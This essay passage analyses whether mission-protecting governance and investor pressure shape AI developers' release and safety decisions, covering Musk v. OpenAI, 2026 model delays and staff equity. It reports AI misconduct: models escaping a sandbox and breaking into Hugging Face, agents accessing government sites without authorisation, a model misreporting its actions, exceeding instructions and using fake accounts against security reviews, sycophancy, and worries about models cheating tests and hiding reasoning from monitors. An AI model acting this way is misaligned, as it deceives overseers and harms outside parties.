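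On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot, according to Fortune (2026).

International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The first two match limits of three and two years before Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, and the third matches a limit of three years before he added Microsoft that November. The jury decided that any harm to Musk came before those dates. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm and Microsoft's first $1 billion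 in 2019.

Time limits like these are a serious problem for enforcing a mission because companies usually move away from their purpose in steps, and the early ones look harmless. Under a three-year limit, a donor who objected to the for-profit arm when OpenAI announced it in March 2019 had until March 2022 to sue, eight months before ChatGPT made that arm famous. A judge could easily have thought the complaint premature then. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, which leaves time to see how a change turns out, but the state has promised not to oppose the 2025 restructuring.

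The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped, because the verdict form required them to skip the remaining questions on any claim they found was filed too late. The verdict is therefore not an approval of OpenAI's restructuring, and it doesn't support Musk's claim that only the timing was in dispute.

The jury heard evidence on this question. Schizer testified that in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit gave up a great deal of value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer said it could have had more money. Both points can be true. A ruling on the merits would have had to decide how hard a charity's directors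 must bargain when the charity is becoming very rich anyway.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He normally can't do so until the judge has resolved the rest of the lawsuit, so on May 19 he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that as of August 10 she had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The case xAI took to the Ninth Circuit against OpenAI that summer concerns trade secrets about data centres.

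The remaining claims are mainly about competition. Musk and xAI say OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, partly by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. The judge doubted these claims in June because competition in AI is fierce, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. In July she appointed someone to mediate the whole dispute. If the parties settle, probably no court will ever decide whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

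### The word "safely"

OpenAI has also changed how it describes that purpose. American nonprofits state their mission on Form 990, a public annual tax return. OpenAI's return for 2023 described a plan to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Altman signed it in November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring.

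Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed the change and linked it to OpenAI's transformation into a more profit-focused business. His essay, which Claims Journal (2026) republished, also noted that the company faced several lawsuits over the safety of its products. Fortune (2026) reported concern that OpenAI would pay less attention to safety as it tried to earn more.

A more innocent possible explanation is that OpenAI replaced an old description with the sentence it uses everywhere else. Its Charter has described the mission in nearly the same words as the new form since 2018, and it discusses safety at length in separate passages. The shorter version arguably still covers safety, because an AI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity.

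Legal duties come from the certificates of incorporation and the agreement with California, not from the tax form. The mission's wording still matters in decisions about safety and security, where the directors may consider only the mission. A director could argue that a quick release benefits humanity by bringing medical discoveries sooner, and the old wording, which named safety, would have made that argument a little harder to make.

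The other deleted phrase probably matters more, and removing it made the form more accurate. A company can promise safety and still sell shares, but OpenAI could hardly keep claiming to be free of any need for financial return just after giving investors ordinary shares without a profit cap.

### What the cases have in common

Legal control gave way, or was never established, when its opponents could supply or withhold something the company needed. At OpenAI, this was the staff's labor and Microsoft's computing power, and at DeepMind it was Google's money. Musk's $97 billion bid for OpenAI failed because he controlled nothing the company depended on. The people charged with protecting a company's mission therefore need to know, besides their legal powers, who could leave, who could cut off computing power, and whether anyone would immediately hire the whole staff.

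None of these cases is a clear test of whether mission control holds. DeepMind's leaders never had the legal power they wanted, and xAI had no guardians. OpenAI is the only frontier developer whose guardians have openly defied its staff and investors, and they did so once, over its chief executive's honesty. Anthropic's trust, whose powers the founders can end if they all agree, has had no known public dispute with the company.

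One failure should only slightly change an estimate of how often mission control fails. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that mission guardians lose half of the challenges to their control or nine-tenths of them. After seeing them lose once, that person should raise the probability of the nine-tenths figure from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent.

Even that calculation assumes that the public hears about every confrontation. Guardians who win a private argument have no reason to announce it, and the company has good reason to keep it quiet. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's say they once saved a factory by winning such an argument, and the public learned of it only because the directors later sued. Guardians who avoid confrontations because they expect to lose also leave no record, so public cases could either understate or overstate how often mission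 control holds.

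## Whether investors' returns drive release and safety decisions

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they doubted his honesty, so his return is weak evidence of what happens when directors and investors disagree about selling a dangerous model. Developers' decisions to release or hold back models are better evidence. Changing who owns a developer can make those decisions more careful only if developers hurry because of pressure from owners.

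### Three reasons to hurry

Investors want returns, and releasing a model brings in money. If pressure for returns is the main reason companies rush releases, a company would rush most when it needs cash or is about to sell shares, and a developer that owed nobody a return would not rush.

Competition would make even a charity hurry, because customers, researchers and influence go to whoever releases first. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams cut their precautions even though they have no investors. On this account, how much developers hurry depends on how close the competition is, and they would all slow down if each could check that the others had.

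Some leaders also believe that they themselves must be first. In a September 2026 essay that NPR quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called it reckless to build AI too fast. A leader who thinks this way would hurry even at a nonprofit with unlimited money, and would let only a rival they trusted go first.

| Main cause of haste | A developer with no investors | A developer short of money | A joint agreement to slow down |
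|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Would take its time | Would hurry more | Investors would resist it, because income would arrive later |
| Rivalry | Would still hurry | Would hurry only if rivals were close | Would work if developers could check on one another |
| Leaders' belief that they must be first | Would still hurry | Would hurry about as much as a rich one | Would work only if leaders trusted the other developers |

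Pressure from investors and pressure from rivals are hard to separate because each adds to the other. Investors pay more for the leading company, and developers need investors' money partly because their rivals spend so much. Fortune (2026) reported the researcher Marks's view that companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Executives also have a reason to blame rivals rather than shareholders, because it sounds better. Altman told a conference in November 2026 that the contest between developers was a "race dynamic in the fog of war".

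Investors cannot overrule Google's co-founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, because the two hold most of the votes. In a February 2025 memo, Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products", according to *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC article republished by NBC Los Angeles. Brin gains when Alphabet's shares rise, but he was already one of the richest people in the world, so rivalry and the wish to be first are more likely motives than financial gain.

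### An unreleased Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The trust did not yet elect any directors, so the founders made this decision. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022 and had no urgent need for revenue.

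OpenAI made the opposite choice that November. Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (New York Times, 2023) reported that executives told staff to get a chatbot ready in about two weeks, using an updated version of an older model. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before its next big model, GPT-4, was ready. They also wanted users' feedback to improve GPT-4.

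OpenAI was also under financial pressure to reach $100 million in revenue to satisfy Microsoft, which committed up to $10 billion more two months later. But ChatGPT was free, and nobody at OpenAI expected it to become so popular, so the reported fear of rivals explains the two-week deadline better. Claude was the kind of chatbot OpenAI feared, and Anthropic's restraint did not reassure OpenAI, which could not know how long that restraint would last.

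OpenAI was the company that hurried, although it had stronger safeguards on paper than Anthropic. It had a return cap and a controlling nonprofit at the time, while Anthropic had neither a cap nor a working trust.

### Shorter safety tests

In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests were finished. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to announce the model ahead of Google.

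The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its most powerful models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible for routine checks, but automation helps less in finding dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

That month OpenAI also revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

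A mistake from the same weeks shows the influence of customers. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". The update flattered users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and explained that the update had scored well in its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

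CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, who described the same shift towards products at Meta and Google. Meta had sidelined its long-standing research laboratory in favour of a product group, and Google had folded one of its research groups into DeepMind. Founders hold most of the votes at both companies, whereas a charity controlled OpenAI, so the shift was not specific to one form of control. But all three companies had shareholders or capped investors waiting for returns, so financial pressure may still have contributed.

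OpenAI has sometimes delayed releases. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for the second time that summer. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes his explanation that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Caution was more valuable because OpenAI could not recall the model once people had copied it. The delay also cost OpenAI little revenue because it planned to give the model away.

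### Five decisions in 2026

| Date | Decision | Who made or requested it | Stated reason | Financial circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic ends its promise to pause alone | Anthropic's leaders and board | A lone pause would not help while rivals carried on | It had just raised money at a valuation of $380 billion |
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos to selected partners | Anthropic | The model could help hackers | It raised $65 billion the next month |
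| June | OpenAI is to release GPT-5.6 in stages | The US government asked for it | Security concerns | OpenAI had just filed confidentially for a listing |
| August | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | OpenAI, under its own framework | Possibly critical hacking ability | It was still preparing to list |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions | Its developer conference was the next day |

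#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a policy under which it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors were racing ahead.

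Kaplan's reason is rivalry, which a company under pressure from investors would also give. A pause would have stopped Anthropic's growth just as it was raising record sums. But in the same month Anthropic turned down valuable business by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. If investors' returns alone had driven the decision, Anthropic would probably have kept the customer.

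#### Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos after finding in its own tests that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with extra safeguards against hacking and against biological and chemical weapons. The original Mythos remained limited to selected partners.

The delay lasted about two months and did not deter investors. Anthropic's May fundraising valued it at more than two and a half times the February figure. Restricting Mythos may have helped promote the company to customers and investors, since it signaled that Anthropic had an unusually powerful model. In this case, caution and returns did not clearly conflict.

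A developer also gives up less than it seems by holding back a model if it keeps using the model itself. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which was better than its public models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using Model 2 and another model "heavily" for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to sell. A model used only internally earns investors no direct income, but it still helps its developer build the next one.

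#### Astra

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It held back certain larger training runs until August 28.

On August 7 OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra was at the critical level,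 and began a limited release on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the delay.

OpenAI called Astra 6.1 its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding computer systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported on September 28 that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the Institute found Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The tests measured different things, and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Even so, a company that evaluates its own products can honestly judge them more favourably than an outsider would.

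That same day OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In some tests, the model had not accurately reported what it had done and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said there was a trade-off, since a model that stops too readily at its limits may give up when a task gets difficult (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

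Jackson points out that the decision had a commercial cost, since it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI was also trying to raise money. A simple theory that companies hurry when they need cash would have predicted a release.

But the faults also made GPT-6.1 a worse product. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want one that misreports what it did, and another break-in would have damaged OpenAI's prospects of a listing. The previous Astra, which had gone on sale less than a month earlier, remained available. Shelving GPT-6.1 could have been the best choice for long-term investors as well as for the public. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

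### What the trust and the committee did

Nobody has publicly credited the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee with any of these delays. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of staff leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the committee oversees the result. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says only that the company's safety judgements "may be" reviewed by the staff group and overseen by the committee.

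The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). The other three members at the time also sat on the company's board. Confidentiality may help managers speak freely to the committee, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it is strict or approves everything. OpenAI could publish the number of delays the committee has requested without revealing anything about a model.

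Less is known about Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's scaling policy provided for the board to consult the trustees before changing the policy, but their advice on dropping the promise to pause is not public. By February 2026 the trust could elect a majority of the board, so its directors could have blocked the change if they had agreed. Kaplan's argument may have persuaded them, or they may have preferred not to test their power.

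There is one reported link between a planned listing and how OpenAI organises its safety work. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, as part of streamlining before an IPO. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its specialists in hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts mostly disagree about what to call the change. Spreading the work among existing teams could weaken it or bring it closer to the people who build the models, and neither account shows which.

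### Caution from the front

Stavros Gadinis told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when "they felt they were leading the pack". If he is right, the delay does not show how the company would behave if it were behind.

Anthropic's earlier conduct supports him. It held back Claude in 2022, when the public had no comparable model, and began to release it after ChatGPT had removed that advantage. Its 2026 policy makes delay depend partly on whether the company is ahead of its competitors. A leader can wait without losing much because its customers have no better alternative and no rival is about to release a model that would make the delay pointless.

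OpenAI's August slowdown is the best counterexample. OpenAI delayed Astra because of a rule it had written earlier, even though Fable 5 had been on sale for two months. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative when Astra came out. The delay was short, however, and it followed a hacking scandal that had drawn the White House's attention. GPT-6.1 is a weaker counterexample, because OpenAI believed by then that Astra, which it was already selling, surpassed Anthropic's best models.

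Both companies now say they would prefer to slow down together. In September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. OpenAI has since promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. These statements fit the rivalry explanation, in which each developer would wait if the others did. However, they require little of the companies until they have to act on them. A joint slowdown might also suit the leaders' investors if it stopped smaller companies from catching up.

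OpenAI postponed its stock market listing and Anthropic went ahead with its own, so Anthropic is now the only one of the two whose safety decisions can affect a daily public share price.

### Staff wealth and the share price

Anthropic's employees have more money at stake than almost any workforce in history. Their equity is worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). The estimate multiplies the shares, options and restricted stock in Anthropic's filings by the IPO price of $83, and it excludes the seven founders.

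Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each, and that 96 per cent would hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million in vested shares. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, notes that both estimates come from models, because Anthropic does not disclose individual holdings. The filing does report that employees with options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, had unrealised gains of $119 billion at the end of September.

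A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the average employee about $4.4 million on paper. That is roughly 23 years' pay at $190,000, the top salary in a 2024 advertisement for an administrative job at the company. Employees can reduce this risk by selling shares. They could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Someone who sells the maximum both times would still hold more than half of their original stake.

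Selling early has also been a mistake so far. In April 2026 Anthropic bought about 180 million shares from holders who included current and former staff, at $25.91 each (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026)). Those shares were worth more than three times as much at the IPO, which gives employees a reason to keep their shares and to care about the next release.

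Great wealth can also make employees more independent. An engineer who has already sold $4 million of shares can resign in protest much more easily than one with a mortgage and no savings. But employees who want no more money for themselves may still want the share price to rise so that they can give more to charity. Anthropic employees who joined before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three shares for every one they give. An employee who pledges $1 million of shares therefore directs $4 million to charity, and a 10 per cent fall in the share price would reduce that by $400,000.

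Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, chose to avoid the conflict by resigning in September after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, though his warning applied to OpenAI as well.

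Anthropic's prospectus warns that pursuing its public benefit could cost shareholders money, according to NDTV Profit. The warning lowers expectations and also protects the board, because shareholders who had read it would struggle to claim that a delay had misled them. Amodei went further on listing day, pledging to resist business pressure and arguing that the money raised "only strengthens our resolve".

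A company with around $250 billion in cash does not need to please investors next month. But no court would enforce Anthropic's pledge, and the company has made and withdrawn a more precise one. The pledge will be more credible if Anthropic keeps it in a quarter when its sales disappoint.

### Doubts among the staff

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the employees mainly worried that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy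 the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that they thought executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees. But staff who hold shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, so their complaints deserve more weight than the same complaints from competitors.

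An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in early trading that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, although AI shares generally had been falling for weeks.

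Employees also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. That choice would help show why a company is rushing, because one run for its investors' returns would want to sell the model, while one whose leaders mainly wanted to be first would accept the lost sales and use the model to build the next one. Keeping the model internal would make outsiders safer from hackers, but not from a model that escaped its developer's control.

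### Safety rankings and ownership

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers on their safety practices. The grades in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* correspond quite closely to the developers' ownership.

| Developer | Who had most control | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most of the board | C+ |
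| OpenAI | A charitable foundation | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | C |
| xAI | Elon Musk | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D |

If ownership made no difference, the two companies with mission guardians would still take the top two of five places by chance one time in ten. The grades also partly measure ownership itself, because the index gives credit for governance structures that support safety. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and this shared history could explain both companies' guardians and their safety research. People who worry about AI tend both to set up trusts and to test their models, and they might keep testing without the trust.

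The Chinese developer DeepSeek got a D even though its founder's hedge fund had funded it, which is a reason to doubt that outside investors are the main problem. The grade may partly reflect how little DeepSeek publishes in forms that Western reviewers look for. The panel graded all these companies before the incidents of 2026, in which models from both top-ranked developers broke into other organisations' systems.

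### Financial pressure in other industries

Other industries have enough companies for researchers to measure how financial pressure affects safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied injuries at American workplaces owned by listed companies. Analysts forecast each company's profits, and missing a forecast by a cent can hurt the share price, so managers about to fall slightly short look for quick savings.

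Caskey and Ozel found that injury and illness rates were roughly 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that met or barely beat earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. In a workforce with 40 injuries a year, that would be two to six more. This is not simply a matter of richer companies being safer, because injuries would then fall steadily as profits rose. Heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending, which can include safety training, help to explain the difference. The effect was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

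The study can't prove that forecasts caused the injuries, since a company rushing to fill orders might both hit its target and hurt more people. The study matters for Anthropic because the company will now face such forecasts for the first time. A developer short of its target in the last weeks of a quarter could close the gap by releasing a model early.

The evidence on nursing homes is stronger and more alarming. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used the records of patients who had short nursing home stays covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Homes that private equity firms had bought admitted healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made them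 look safer than they were.

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using distance. Patients tend to go to a nearby nursing home, and how far they live from one owned by private equity has little to do with how ill they are. By comparing patients who lived at different distances, the researchers estimated that going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death during the stay or the following 90 days by about 11 per cent, for example from 18 in every 100 patients to about 20. An earlier version of the study estimated roughly 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. After private equity bought them, the homes cut back on nurses and complied less well with care standards.

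The estimate applies to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, and other researchers have found less harm. Huang and Bowblis (2019) studied long-term residents of Ohio nursing homes and found no clear difference in quality under private equity ownership.

Private equity ownership does not always make a company more dangerous. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought listed American companies, but found no such fall when the company was already private. One possible explanation is that leaving the stock market freed managers from the quarterly pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied. Another is that worker injuries cost an employer money in insurance and lost time, while a frail patient's death costs a nursing home very little.

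The risks AI developers pose to outsiders look more like those of nursing homes, because the harm to strangers when a hospital is hacked does not appear in the developer's accounts. But nursing homes do not race to be first with a new product. These studies give good reason to think that owners' financial demands can lead to deaths, but they do not show how much AI developers would still rush without those demands.
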